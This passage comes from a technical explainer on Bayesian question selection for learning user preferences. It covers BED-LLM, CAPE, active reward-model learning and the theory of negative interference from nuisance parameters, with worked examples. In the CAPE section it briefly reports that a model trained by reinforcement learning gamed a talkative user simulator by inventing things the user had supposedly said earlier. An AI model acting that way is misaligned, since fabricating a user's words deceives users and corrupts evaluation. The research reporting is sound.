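Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule only on simulated users. They used 100 of them to choose a cost that would make the learner stop once its estimates had levelled off, and another 100 to test its performance. The learner stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. The learner calculated both quantities itself, so the test could not show whether real people would have wanted it to stop earlier.

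The 2020 paper gives a proof that this is the best time to stop. But the proof adds up the value of a series of questions fixed in advance, and a learner that can decide after each answer may do better to continue. If the cost per screen in the settings example is raised to 0.15 nats, the rule ends the interview after one answer of "privacy", because a second screen would yield only 0.146 nats. But there is an 18% chance that the second answer would contradict the first, and a third screen would then be worth 0.368 nats. If the assistant shows the second screen, and the third only after a contradiction, it gains 0.213 nats on average for an average cost of 0.177, so continuing is better than stopping even when gains and costs are measured as the rule measures them.

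An earlier guarantee had a similar problem. The 2019 paper stated that picking the best next question each time would always do nearly as well as the best possible sequence of questions. The 2020 paper withdrew that claim because the mathematical result behind it does not apply when one answer can make another question more informative. The case for choosing questions this way therefore rests on how well it does in tests.

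### Questions from language models

A robot's designer can list the features of a movement, but nobody can list everything a person might want from a chatbot. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to produce the hypotheses, questions and probabilities. They tested the method mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which the learner must identify something by asking yes-or-no questions.

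BED-LLM starts by prompting the model for a varied batch of guesses that fit the answers so far. Many of the guesses don't fit. After learning that the target was a man associated with civil rights or social justice, one model still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Models also repeat the same names. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 guesses independently at one point in a game, most were the same few famous people. BED-LLM therefore checks each guess by having the model estimate how likely each earlier answer would be if the guess were right. It discards any guess that makes one of the answers too improbable, removes duplicates, gives the remaining guesses equal probability, and keeps them for the next round.

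The model then proposes several questions. For each question, BED-LLM uses the model's probabilities for the possible answers under each guess to calculate the expected information gain. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a game in which the remaining guesses include Barack Obama, Elvis Presley and the street artist Banksy. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 bits because it divides the guesses fairly evenly and anyone who knows who the person is can answer it. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as hard to predict, but it would still be hard to predict if the learner knew who the person was, so that question scores 0.01 bits.

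Choudhury and colleagues ran the game with six language models and three categories of target (animals, celebrities and things), each with 100 targets. They also tried several simpler methods, and versions of BED-LLM with one part changed. The averages below give equal weight to all 18 combinations of model and category.

| How the learner chose questions | Targets identified |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 70.7% |
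| BED-LLM, scoring only how unpredictable the answer is | 57.6% |
| Question that splits the guesses most evenly | 55.4% |
| BED-LLM, using the model's probabilities for guesses given answers | 42.2% |
| Prompt to reason and then ask | 39.5% |
| BED-LLM's candidate questions, but the model picks one | 38.6% |
| Prompt to ask an informative question | 30.3% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 26.8% |

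In the last row, a learner that calculates information gain without the check does slightly worse than a model that asks questions without calculating it. If the learner's guesses contradict the answers it has already heard, the highest-scoring question only helps it choose between possibilities that those answers have ruled out.

The fourth row shows a problem specific to language models. Information gain can be calculated from the probabilities of answers given guesses, or of guesses given answers. The two calculations normally give the same result because of Bayes' rule, but a language model produces each set of probabilities separately, so they may not agree. Choudhury and colleagues found the model's uncertainty more trustworthy for a short answer than for an open-ended guess, and the choice of which set to use made a difference of 28 percentage points by itself.

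All the answers came from language models, either a separate copy of the one asking the questions or a different model. A copy models how people answer in the same way as the questioner, including any factual errors. BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model answered, which makes the result more convincing. But all six models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions without BED-LLM.

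For a task closer to preference elicitation, Choudhury and colleagues wrote 200 one-paragraph profiles of people's taste in films. A model played the person in each profile and answered five multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the learner recommended ten films, and that model rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model prompted to generate its own questions. The improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions, and it was clearest when the learner and the model answering it were different kinds of model.

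Scoring questions only by how unpredictable their answers are did no better than prompting here. It can favour asking about someone's favourite ice cream, which is hard to predict but has nothing to do with films.

### Questions for new users

An assistant meeting someone for the first time has no previous answers from them, but it may have data about other people. Someone who asks how to treat lower back pain may be a physiotherapist who wants the evidence behind each treatment, or a patient who wants plain instructions. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use the fact that such preferences are often correlated. For example, people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too, so an answer about one can help the learner predict the other.

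The CAPE method first uses other people's complete preference profiles to learn how preferences are connected. One version assumes that every user belongs to one of several types, each with its own typical preferences. A new user's answers change the probability of each type, which changes the predictions for every preference the assistant hasn't asked about. CAPE asks the question with the highest expected information gain about the user's type. Another version uses linear regression instead of types. After five questions, CAPE passes its predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

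Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social reasoning problems from an existing benchmark, with 50 simulated users per problem. The assistant could ask about 15 preferences for each problem, but a typical user cared about only two to four of them, so most random questions would have been wasted. The main baseline was an eight-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask useful questions. It received a reward only at the end of each conversation, so it got no direct feedback on which questions had helped.

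CAPE's responses matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the trained model, and it needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer interactions. Its regression version had only about 12,000 parameters. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE also asked them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases, compared with 0% to 28% for the trained model.

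Bose and colleagues found that the learned connections between preferences contributed most to this advantage. Adaptive choice accounted for a smaller part, saving about one further question per conversation, which is still worthwhile when a conversation has only five. But the headline comparison does not isolate the effect of information gain, because it compares a learner that learned from complete profiles with one that learned only from final scores.

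The simulated users answered briefly and volunteered nothing. The benchmark's creators had asked people to check that the simulation was realistic, but no real user answered CAPE's questions. The test problems were new to the learner, but the user profiles came from the same benchmark as those it had learned from. An assistant with real users would depend on connections found in one group of people also holding in another.

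The researchers also tried a more cooperative simulator, which elaborated on each answer. The model trained by reinforcement learning exploited this by inventing things the user had supposedly said earlier, which the simulator accepted. A real person would probably have objected, so a more talkative simulator is not necessarily more realistic.

### Comparisons for reward models

Developers of language models may need thousands of human comparisons to train a reward model. Retraining the reward model after every answer would take too long, so they usually select a batch of comparisons and have people judge them all. A learner that scores each comparison separately is likely to fill the batch with near-duplicates, because similar comparisons get similar scores.

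The settings example shows how much this overstates the benefit. If the assistant scores two wordings of the plain screen before it has an answer to either, each scores 0.368 nats, for a total of 0.736. Together they would yield only 0.514 nats, because the second answer partly repeats the first.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of redundancy when comparisons are selected by a reward model's uncertainty. Its remedy, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score to reward variety among the selected prompts. Variety is measured by the entropy of the prompts in the language model's internal representation, where similar texts lie close together. On two datasets of human preferences, BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection. The labels were judgements that real people had already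 made, so neither the learner's assumptions nor its choice of questions could influence the answers. In a live interview, the choice of questions might affect the answers if people grow tired or lose interest.

A reward model also needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty, which takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a faster method called PreferenceEKF. It lets the network's parameters vary in only 200 directions and tracks the uncertainty in those directions with an extended Kalman filter, a technique engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter updates its estimate after each answer without reprocessing the old ones. To score a question, the program draws 100 versions of the reward model from the filter's current estimate and calculates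 the information gain from their predictions.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF and four older methods on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each method started with eight answered comparisons and could ask for 60 more from a pool of 150,000. A simulated person answered according to the Bradley–Terry model with known rewards, and 5% to 15% of the answers were mistakes. All five methods also used the Bradley–Terry model to interpret the answers, so the simulated person largely matched the assumptions built into the methods.

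They ran every method with both chosen and random questions, so this is the most direct test of what choosing contributes. They scored each run by how well the reward model predicted new answers, averaged over the whole run. Choosing by information gain helped an ensemble of five networks most, raising its score by 0.12. It raised the scores of two other methods by 0.03 and 0.04, and did nothing for a fourth, which switches off random parts of a single network. For PreferenceEKF itself, the improvement was 0.01, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.077).

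PreferenceEKF was nevertheless among the best performers. With chosen questions, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble did with chosen questions. Even with random questions, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. At least on these tasks, a better way of learning from answers raised scores more than a better way of choosing questions. PreferenceEKF also took about 12 minutes, while the slowest method took 13 hours.

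Information gain was the best overall of the three scores used to choose questions. When PreferenceEKF and its closest rival instead chose questions by the disagreement between sampled models, or by how unpredictable the answer was, neither did better than with random questions.

Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour, however. When Zhou and Biyik used the reward models to train controllers for the simulated robots, the controllers performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model. In most cases they came close to controllers trained on the true rewards, so there may have been little room for improvement.

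Zhou and Biyik also ran a test with real comparisons by crowdworkers in place of the simulated answers. All five methods predicted these answers poorly, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowdworkers wanted different things, while the learners model all the answers as coming from one person.

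## When does an answer move the learner away from the truth?

ETIG is an average over everyone the learner might be questioning. In the settings example, the assistant expects the ticked screen to yield 0.293 nats about the user's preference, partly because it assumes nine users in ten are attentive. But it is questioning one user, who either reads the screen or doesn't. Sloman and colleagues showed that the learner's gain from one particular person can be negative, even if the learner does every calculation correctly.

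### Measuring progress towards the truth

Let θ* be the preference the person really has, and ψ* the real value of the nuisance parameter. The realised target information gain is

r*(x) = average over y of ln( p(θ* | y, x) / p(θ*) )

The average is over the person's real answers, which have probabilities p(y | x, θ*, ψ*). If r* is positive, the person's answers tend to raise the probability the learner gives to their true preference. An r* of 0.69 nats corresponds to doubling that probability, and −0.69 to halving it.

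r* depends on what the user really values, while the divergence of the posterior from the prior does not. The answer "privacy" on the ticked screen counts as a gain of 0.507 nats if the user values privacy and a loss of 1.080 nats if the user values convenience.

r* averages over answers, so it is negative only when the person's answers mislead the learner on average. A single slip isn't enough to make it negative. For example, an attentive user who values convenience picks the wrong option one time in ten. The assistant loses 1.080 nats when that happens and gains 0.583 nats when the user picks the right option, so r* for this user is 0.417 nats.

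The learner can't calculate r* because it doesn't know θ* and ψ*. Researchers can calculate it for a simulated person because they chose those values. The learner can average r* over its own probabilities for θ and ψ, which gives ETIG, and ETIG is never negative. So if the learner's probabilities match the population, its gains on some people at least balance its losses on others.

### Why a learner without nuisance parameters is safe

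By Bayes' rule, p(θ* | y) / p(θ*) = p(y | θ*) / p(y). An answer y therefore raises the probability of the true preference θ* whenever someone with that preference is more likely to give it than people in general are.

If there are no nuisance parameters and the learner has the right formula for how people answer, p(y | θ*) is the true distribution of this person's answers. Then r* is the divergence of that distribution from the learner's overall prediction, p(y). A divergence is never negative, so r* can't be either.

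This holds even if the learner starts with a badly mistaken prior. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a user values privacy, but the user values convenience. It shows the plain screen, which default-takers answer like everyone else. The assistant expects to gain 0.146 nats but actually gains 1.238 nats on average, because most of the answers contradict its belief. It would fail to learn only if its prior gave the truth a probability of zero.

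*List of Properties*, by the statistician I. J. Good, gives a closely related rule as a theorem. It concerns the log-factor, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if a hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the hypothesis is true, the expected log-factor is positive unless the experiment is irrelevant to the hypothesis, in which case it is zero. Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked, had remarked on the same thing.

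With nuisance parameters, the rule still holds on average across people who share a preference, but it doesn't guarantee a gain from each person. If one in ten is a default-taker, as the assistant assumes, the ticked screen yields an average of 0.275 nats about users who value convenience.

### Two divergences

Sloman and colleagues express r* as a difference between two divergences, which makes it easier to see where the harm comes from. D is the divergence of the person's real answers from the learner's overall prediction, p(y). Dθ* is the divergence of those same answers from what the learner expects of someone with the person's true preference, p(y | θ*). If we write p*(y) for the person's real answer probabilities, then

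r* = average of ln( p(y | θ*) / p(y) )

= average of ln( p*(y) / p(y) ) − average of ln( p*(y) / p(y | θ*) )

= D − Dθ*

All three averages are over the person's real answers. The second line multiplies and divides by p*(y) inside the logarithm, which changes nothing. (The proof in the paper's appendix has a plus sign where the minus should be. With a plus, r* could never be negative, so this is clearly a misprint.)

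D measures how much this person's answers differ from the learner's general expectations, and so how much the learner can learn from them. Dθ* measures how atypical the person is among people who share their preference. Dθ* is zero when there are no nuisance parameters, but it can exceed D when there are. r* is then negative, which Sloman and colleagues call negative interference.

The ticked screen gives these values for the four kinds of user, in nats:

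| Kind of user | Share assumed | D | Dθ* | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values privacy, attentive | 45% | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| Values privacy, default-taker | 5% | 0.417 | 0.014 | 0.403 |
| Values convenience, attentive | 45% | 0.444 | 0.028 | 0.417 |
| Values convenience, default-taker | 5% | 0.417 | 1.415 | −0.997 |

Weighted by the assumed shares, the last column averages 0.293 nats, which is the ETIG.

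The user in the last row leaves "privacy" ticked 95% of the time, but the assistant expects only 18.5% of people who value convenience to do so. That mismatch makes Dθ* large. When the box stays ticked, the assistant's probability that the user values convenience falls from 0.50 to 0.17. When the user unticks it, that probability rises to 0.90. An r* of −0.997 means that the true preference typically ends up with about 37% of its earlier probability.

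The assistant gets no sign that anything has gone wrong. The answer "privacy" makes it just as certain as it would if the user really valued privacy, so the question has worked by the assistant's own measure.

The second row shows that a habit can also help by accident. A default-taker who values privacy gives the assistant more apparent information than an attentive user with the same preference, because the default matches what they want. The assistant is right about this user for a poor reason, but r* measures only whether its probabilities moved towards the truth.

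The plain screen causes no negative interference. Default-takers answer it like everyone else, so Dθ* is zero and r* is 0.368 nats for all four kinds of user. A nuisance parameter does harm only through questions whose answers it affects.

### When the assumed shares are wrong

All of this can happen even when the assistant assumes the right proportion of default-takers. In that case, negative interference happens by chance to one user in twenty, and the ticked screen still helps on average.

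The average can also turn negative if the assistant assumes the wrong proportion of default-takers. Suppose it keeps assuming 10%. If more than about 29% of the users who value convenience are default-takers, the ticked screen on average moves the assistant away from the truth about them. The default suits users who value privacy, so their answers partly offset this. Averaged over both groups, r* turns negative when more than about 55% of all users are default-takers.

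A more realistic assumption about how many users accept defaults would limit the damage. For a default-taker who values convenience, r* would be −1.50 nats if the assistant assumed that everyone was attentive, −1.00 if it assumed that one user in ten accepted defaults, and −0.28 if it assumed that half did. But if it assumed that half did, the assistant would learn less from some attentive users. It would gain 0.089 nats instead of 0.300 from an attentive user who values privacy, because it would attribute many of the "privacy" answers to the default. The assistant could lose less by first finding out whether the user accepts defaults.

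### A guarantee of harm

Theorem 4.5 of Sloman and colleagues' paper gives a ceiling for r*. It relies on the fact that the learner's overall prediction is a mixture of its predictions for each possible preference. The divergence from a mixture is never more than the average divergence from its parts. If Dother is the average divergence of the person's answers from what the learner expects of people with the other preferences, weighted by the prior, then for a preference with a finite number of possible values

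r* ≤ (1 − p(θ*)) × (Dother − Dθ*)

When the person's answers fit the other preferences better, on average, than they fit the true one, the right-hand side is negative and harm is certain. In the settings example, the only other preference is privacy. A default-taker leaves "privacy" ticked with probability 0.95, and the assistant expects people who value privacy to do so with probability 0.905. These probabilities are close, so Dother is only 0.014. For a default-taker who values convenience, the upper bound on r* is 0.5 × (0.014 − 1.415) = −0.70 nats. The actual r* is −0.997, which is below the bound.

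With a continuous preference, the theorem also requires that the learner's predictions don't change too abruptly near θ*. *Proxy-informed Bayesian transfer learning with unknown sources* (Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski, 2024) restates the result more simply as r* ≤ A(B − Δ). Here Δ is the same quantity as Dθ*, the misspecification of the learner's answer model for people with the true preference. The paper treats A and B as constants that do not depend on Δ. In the settings example, A is 0.5, B is 0.014 and Δ is 1.415.

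In the simpler form, a large enough Δ always leads to harm if B stays the same. But a change in the person's habits can alter both Δ and B, because it alters how well their answers fit every preference. For an attentive user who values convenience, Dother is 1.803 and the ceiling is 0.89 nats, more than twice the real gain of 0.417. We learn very little from a positive ceiling, because r* can still be negative.

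### Harm without limit

In the settings example, one answer can do only limited harm. The most misleading user would value privacy but always answer "convenience", which gives an r* of −1.57 nats. Theorem 4.8 shows that in other models the harm has no limit, and a linear model with a single numerical answer illustrates why.

Suppose the answer y is normal with mean θx₁ + ψx₂ and variance 1, where θ is the preference and ψ is the nuisance parameter. The numbers x₁ and x₂ describe the question and determine how strongly the answer depends on θ and ψ. The learner has a standard normal prior for both. It asks a question with x = (1, 1), so the answer is the sum of the preference, the nuisance parameter and noise.

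The learner's overall prediction for y is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, one unit each from θ, ψ and the noise. Given θ, the variance is 2, so the learner's expected information gain about the preference is ½ ln(3/2), or 0.203 nats.

Take a person whose true θ is 0. Their answers really have mean ψ and variance 1. The standard formula for the divergence between two normal distributions gives

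D = ½ ln 3 + (1 + ψ²)/6 − ½

Dθ* = ½ ln 2 + (1 + ψ²)/4 − ½

r* = D − Dθ* = ½ ln(3/2) − (1 + ψ²)/12 ≈ 0.119 − ψ²/12

Both divergences grow as ψ moves away from zero, but Dθ* grows faster. The gain is negative when ψ is above about 1.20 or below about −1.20.

| ψ | Learner's average estimate of θ (truth: 0) | r* (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.214 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.631 |
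| 5 | 1.67 | −1.964 |
| 10 | 3.33 | −8.214 |

The learner can't separate the effects of θ, ψ and noise on an answer, so it attributes an equal share to each and estimates θ as a third of the answer. The posterior for θ has a standard deviation of 0.82 whatever the answer is, even if it is extreme enough to make a person suspect a problem. As ψ grows, the estimate moves further from the truth, and the log probability the learner assigns to the truth falls with the square of this error.

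A true θ of 0 is an unfavourable case because the learner's prior is already centred there, so the learner has little to gain. r* also depends on the sign of the nuisance ψ. For a person with θ = 2, r* is about 2.04 nats when ψ = 3, because ψ pushes the answer in the same direction as the preference, and about −1.96 nats when ψ = −3.

The learner's prior gives a probability of about 0.3% to values of ψ beyond 3 in either direction, so the losses at such values barely affect the learner's expectations. The lack of a limit on these losses matters when the prior is wrong. The learner assumes that ψ varies among people with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation were more than about 1.85, r* would be negative on average over everyone, including those for whom ψ happens to help.

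The ceiling from Theorem 4.5 can't be used to detect harm here, because it stays positive even when the harm to the learner is unlimited. Applying the argument for a finite number of preferences to this model with θ = 0 gives a ceiling of 0.25 nats for every value of ψ. A large positive ψ makes the answers fit positive preferences better but negative ones much worse. The average misfit of the other preferences therefore rises as fast as Dθ*, and the difference between the two never changes.

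### Asking again

The usual way to deal with noisy answers is to collect more of them, because independent errors tend to cancel out, but this doesn't remove the error caused by a nuisance parameter that stays the same across answers.

Suppose the learner in the linear model keeps repeating the question with x = (1, 1), and the person has θ = 0 and ψ = 3. The noise averages out, and the learner's posterior for θ + ψ converges to 3. The answers don't show how to divide that sum, so the learner's estimates of θ and ψ each approach 1.5. The standard deviation of its posterior for θ falls to 0.71, and r* for the whole series of answers approaches −1.90 nats, three times the loss from a single answer.

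The learner does slightly better in the settings example. Suppose the user values convenience but accepts whatever is ticked by default, and the assistant shows them a series of differently worded screens with "privacy" already ticked. The user leaves it ticked every time. The assistant's probability that the user values convenience falls from 0.50 to 0.17 after the first screen and 0.105 after the third. It then starts to rise, because an attentive user who valued privacy would have slipped by now, so a long run without slips suggests someone who accepts defaults. But it takes 16 screens to get back to 0.17. The probability will never pass 0.50, however many screens the assistant shows, because the answers of someone who accepts defaults give no evidence about whether they value convenience.

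### How often it happens in simulations

Sloman and colleagues also sampled cases in three synthetic settings and counted how often r* was negative.

| Setting | Cases with negative interference |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 42% |
| Preference choice | 25% |
| Gaussian process | 58% |

A Gaussian process is a model that assigns probabilities to whole curves, so the learner does not have to assume a straight line or any other fixed shape.

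The preference setting is the closest to elicitation. It uses the yes-or-no model from the earlier ETIG calculation, where the probability of a yes is 1 / (1 + exp(ψx − θ)) and both unknowns have normal priors centred on zero. At x = 0, the nuisance parameter ψ drops out and negative interference is impossible. Further from zero, ψx can outweigh the preference θ. Someone with θ = 2 and ψ = 0.1 says yes with probability 0.88 at x = 0 but only 0.05 at x = 50. Under the learner's prior, positive and negative values of ψ are equally likely, so a person with a positive θ is more likely than not to say yes at any x. Each time this person says no, the answer therefore counts as evidence against their true preference.

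Sloman and colleagues adapted this setting from an example in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019), where the learner looks for the point at which a person is indifferent between two options. The person's response depends on the gap between the question and the indifference point, plus random noise that grows as the question moves away from zero. The prior for the indifference point is normal with mean −20 and standard deviation 20, and the questions run from −80 to 80. Answers to questions far from zero are unreliable in this example too, but the learner knows exactly how unreliable. The noise is drawn anew for each response, so the learner's prediction for someone with a given indifference point is correct and r* can't be negative. Sloman and colleagues' version instead has an unknown ψ that is fixed for each person, which makes negative interference possible.

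The three percentages show that negative interference occurs in standard models with ordinary priors. In the Gaussian process setting, it affected more than half the sampled cases. The percentages don't estimate how often it happens with real users, because no people answered any questions and the researchers chose both the questions and the distributions of θ and ψ.

The choice of question alone can greatly change the share of people whose answers move the learner away from the truth. In the linear model with x = (1, 1), r* is negative for about 22% of simulated people drawn from the learner's own priors. With x = (1, 10), which makes the answer depend much more on the nuisance parameter, the share is about 43%. Yet the average loss among those cases falls from 0.26 to 0.07 nats, because the learner's model treats the second answer as weak evidence about θ and its beliefs hardly change.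 For real users, the share would depend on how their habits vary and which questions the learner asks, and it would need to be reported with the size of the losses, since a higher share can come with much less harm.

### Does choosing the questions make it worse?

So far the question has been the same regardless of the learner's beliefs. A learner that picks its own questions relies on its assumptions both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answers.

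*Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2023), an earlier study in psychology, separates these two effects. It simulates experiments in which a program picks each stimulus by its expected information gain, but the program's prior doesn't match the population of participants. The simulations cover parameter estimation and model selection. In parameter estimation, the program is given the right model of behaviour and measures a trait of one participant, such as a student's ability. In model selection, the program is used to find out which of several models describes the participant, for example which formula links the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels.

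For parameter estimation, choosing stimuli by information gain still worked better than other experimental designs, despite the mismatched priors. The parameters were the only unknown, so a wrong prior could slow the program down but could not make the average answer misleading. In model selection, however, mismatched priors could lead the program to favour the wrong model, and choosing stimuli by information gain made this worse.

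The analysis of r* explains why the two cases differ. In model selection the target is the model, and the parameters inside each model are nuisance parameters. To predict a participant's response under a given model, the program must average over the prior on that model's parameters. If the prior is wrong, the true model can predict poorly and lose to a false one whose prior happens to fit the participant better. The program also looks for stimuli on which the models' predictions differ most, and some of those differences may come from the mistaken priors.

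In all these simulations, the possibilities the learner considered included the right description of the person. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study learners whose model is wrong for every value of its parameters. Earlier work had shown that such a learner makes larger errors when the questions it learned from differ from the cases it later has to predict. Tang and colleagues found a second influence on these errors, which they call error amplification or de-amplification. When the model is wrong, a set of questions therefore can't be judged only by how closely it resembles those later cases.

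## Why does the learner not ask the questions that would protect it?

The assistant in the settings example misjudges one kind of user, who values convenience but leaves "privacy" ticked out of habit. It could learn that this user accepts defaults by asking the control question about duplicate notifications. But people will answer only a limited number of questions, and each one about their habits leaves one fewer for finding out what they value. In their 2023 draft, Sloman and colleagues call this a dilemma and compare it to the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, except that here both options are exploration.

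### What the control question would change

Suppose every real choice on the device comes with "privacy" already ticked, so the assistant can't use the plain screen. It asks the control question, and the user leaves the duplicate notifications on. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user is a default-taker rises from 0.10 to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or 0.68. The assistant now expects a user who values convenience to leave "privacy" ticked with probability 0.68 instead of 0.185 (the two figures of 0.68 match by coincidence). For a default-taker who values convenience, this changes the effect of the next ticked screen as follows.

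| Ticked screen | Without the control question | After the user keeps the duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.417 | 0.089 |
| Dθ* | 1.415 | 0.229 |
| r* | −0.997 | −0.140 |
| ETIG | 0.293 | 0.057 |

The harm shrinks to about a seventh of what it was. The assistant also expects much less from the ticked screen, because it no longer takes the answer at face value.

Some harm remains because the assistant still assigns a probability of 0.32 to the user being attentive. If the assistant were certain that the user accepted defaults, r* would be close to zero but still not positive. Asking control questions can keep the assistant from believing something false about this user, but it can't reveal what the user wants, however many the assistant asks.

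A learner that maximises ETIG nevertheless shows the ticked screen first, because the control question has an ETIG of zero.

ETIG already favours questions that the nuisance parameter can't affect, provided they are informative enough about the preference, so the same learner would choose the plain screen if it were available. The problem arises when the learner has no such question.

This seems to have happened in the preference simulations too. The greedy learner's choice harmed about a quarter of the simulated people, so x = 0, the harmless question with the highest ETIG, was apparently not on the list of allowed questions. Sloman and colleagues mention in the draft that they shifted the list slightly because two questions could tie for the highest score when only one of them was harmful. If zero had been on the original list, it would have had the highest score alone. They also found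 many cases in which the greedy question did harm and another question on the list would have avoided it.

### Why looking ahead is not enough

The greedy rule scores only the next question, but that does not seem to be why the assistant leaves out the protective questions. Suppose the assistant can ask exactly two questions and plans both in advance. It could show two differently worded ticked screens, or ask the control question and then show one ticked screen. The table gives the total r* for each plan, in nats.

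| Kind of user | Share assumed | Two ticked screens | Control question and ticked screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values privacy, attentive | 45% | 0.432 | 0.347 |
| Values privacy, default-taker | 5% | 0.513 | 0.106 |
| Values convenience, attentive | 45% | 0.536 | 0.375 |
| Values convenience, default-taker | 5% | −1.381 | −0.206 |
| Average (total ETIG) | | 0.392 | 0.320 |

By the assistant's own probabilities, no plan for two questions has a higher total ETIG than two ticked screens, even if the second question can depend on the first answer. The control question greatly helps one user in twenty. With two ticked screens, the probability the assistant gives to that user's true preference typically falls to a quarter of its starting value, while with the control question it falls only to about four fifths. But the other nineteen gain less when the control question is asked, because the assistant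 gets one fewer answer about what they value.

So the learner is choosing correctly by its own standard, which lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for a few. A designer who considers that loss unacceptable would have to use a different score.

In a longer interview, the greedy learner eventually asks the control question. If the user leaves "privacy" ticked on two screens, a third ticked screen has an ETIG of less than 0.001 nats, while the control question's has risen to 0.118. By then the assistant is fairly sure that the user values privacy, and if it is wrong, the most likely reason is that the user accepts defaults. If the user then leaves the duplicate notifications on, the probability that they value convenience goes back up from 0.11 to 0.41. Asking the control question late still corrects much of the error because the assistant has kept a probability for every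 combination of preference and habit, so it can reinterpret the earlier answers.

Many interviews would end before that. After a single answer of "privacy", another ticked screen has an ETIG of 0.058 nats and the control question has one of 0.049. An assistant that stops when no question has an ETIG of at least 0.1 nats, as in the earlier stopping-rule example, would stop after that answer. It would assign privacy a probability of 0.83 and have no evidence that the answer had misled it.

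### Does the harm grow with more answers?

Sloman and colleagues argue in the draft that a learner pursuing only the target can do more and more harm as it collects data. If its questions reveal nothing about ψ for people with the true preference, Dθ* stays the same, while D should fall as the learner gets better at predicting answers. Since r* is D minus Dθ*, it falls too.

The settings example supports only part of this argument. Suppose the assistant can use the plain screen once and then has to use a ticked one. The plain screen gives no information about defaults, so Dθ* for the ticked screen stays at 1.415. But a default-taker who values convenience answers the plain screen correctly nine times in ten. After a correct answer, the assistant expects "convenience" on the next screen, so D rises to 1.107 and r* improves from −0.997 to −0.308. D falls only if the user answers the plain screen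 incorrectly, in which case it drops to 0.065 and r* is −1.350. On average r* is −0.412, less than half the original harm.

D therefore need not fall as answers come in. It falls when the learner becomes more confident in a wrong preference that predicts the person's answers well. A series of individually reliable questions would not have this effect.

The draft also includes an example in which the question with the highest ETIG has an ELIG of zero. The learner can measure either the target or the nuisance parameter, but not both at once, so it measures the target. This proves that the two aims can compete for the same questions, but it doesn't show any danger, because the nuisance parameter has no effect on a measurement of the target alone.

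### Does knowing the habit help?

Asking about habits makes sense only if better knowledge of ψ improves the learner's predictions for people who share the person's preference. Theorem 4.11 of the final paper by Sloman and colleagues is meant to show this. According to the theorem, when the learner faces negative interference, moving a fraction α of its prior for ψ onto the true value reduces a lower bound on Dθ*.

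The bound in question, Lemma 4.10, can't support that conclusion. Let Q be the person's real answer probabilities, and P the learner's prediction for someone with their preference. Changing the prior turns the prediction into αQ + (1 − α)P. The bound is

D(Q ‖ αQ + (1 − α)P) ≥ −ln(α + (1 − α)E)

where E = Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y), summed over the answers the person might give.

Q(y) cancels, so E is the sum of P(y). If the learner and the person have the same set of possible answers, that sum is 1 and the bound is −ln 1 = 0 for every α, so it can't fall as α rises. This is true of the logistic choice model, where every answer has some chance of occurring.

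The error is in the proof, which replaces 1 divided by the average of Q/P with the average of P/Q. These can differ widely. On the ticked screen, for a default-taker who values convenience, the first is 0.205 and the second is 1.

The underlying idea is nevertheless correct, and we can prove it more directly. Let f(α) be the divergence on the left-hand side of the bound. The function −ln is convex, and α enters linearly inside it, so f is convex too. This means that its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. At α = 1, the prediction equals Q and the divergence is zero. Therefore

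f(α) ≤ (1 − α) f(0)

Moving 30% of the prior onto the truth removes at least 30% of Dθ*. The same argument works from any starting value of α, so Dθ* keeps falling until it reaches zero. Unlike the published theorem, this result applies to the divergence itself rather than to a bound on it, and it holds whether or not the learner faces negative interference.

In the settings example, raising the probability of a default-taker from 0.10 to 0.68 corresponds to α = 0.64. Dθ* then falls from 1.415 to 0.229, below the inequality's upper bound of 0.505.

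A lower Dθ* doesn't always mean a higher r*, because D changes too. A default-taker who values privacy benefits by accident when the assistant believes their answers. If this user keeps the duplicate notifications, their r* on the next ticked screen drops from 0.403 to 0.087, and the assistant learns less from them even though it now understands them better.

Asking about a habit can also move the prior away from the truth. One attentive user in twenty leaves the duplicates on by mistake, and the assistant then wrongly treats them as a probable default-taker. If that user values privacy, the assistant gains only 0.025 nats from the ticked screen instead of 0.300.

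### A learner that knows when it is being misled

In the draft, Sloman and colleagues simulated two learners to see how much switching between the two kinds of question could help. One always maximised ETIG. The other, which they called an oracle, could calculate r* for the person it was questioning. It maximised ELIG when there was a threat of negative interference and ETIG otherwise.

They ran this comparison in their preference-choice model and in a linear model with four inputs. In the linear model, the target affected the answers through only one input. A hidden variable kept that input close to zero and the other three near 10, so the nuisance parameters caused nearly all the variation in the answers.

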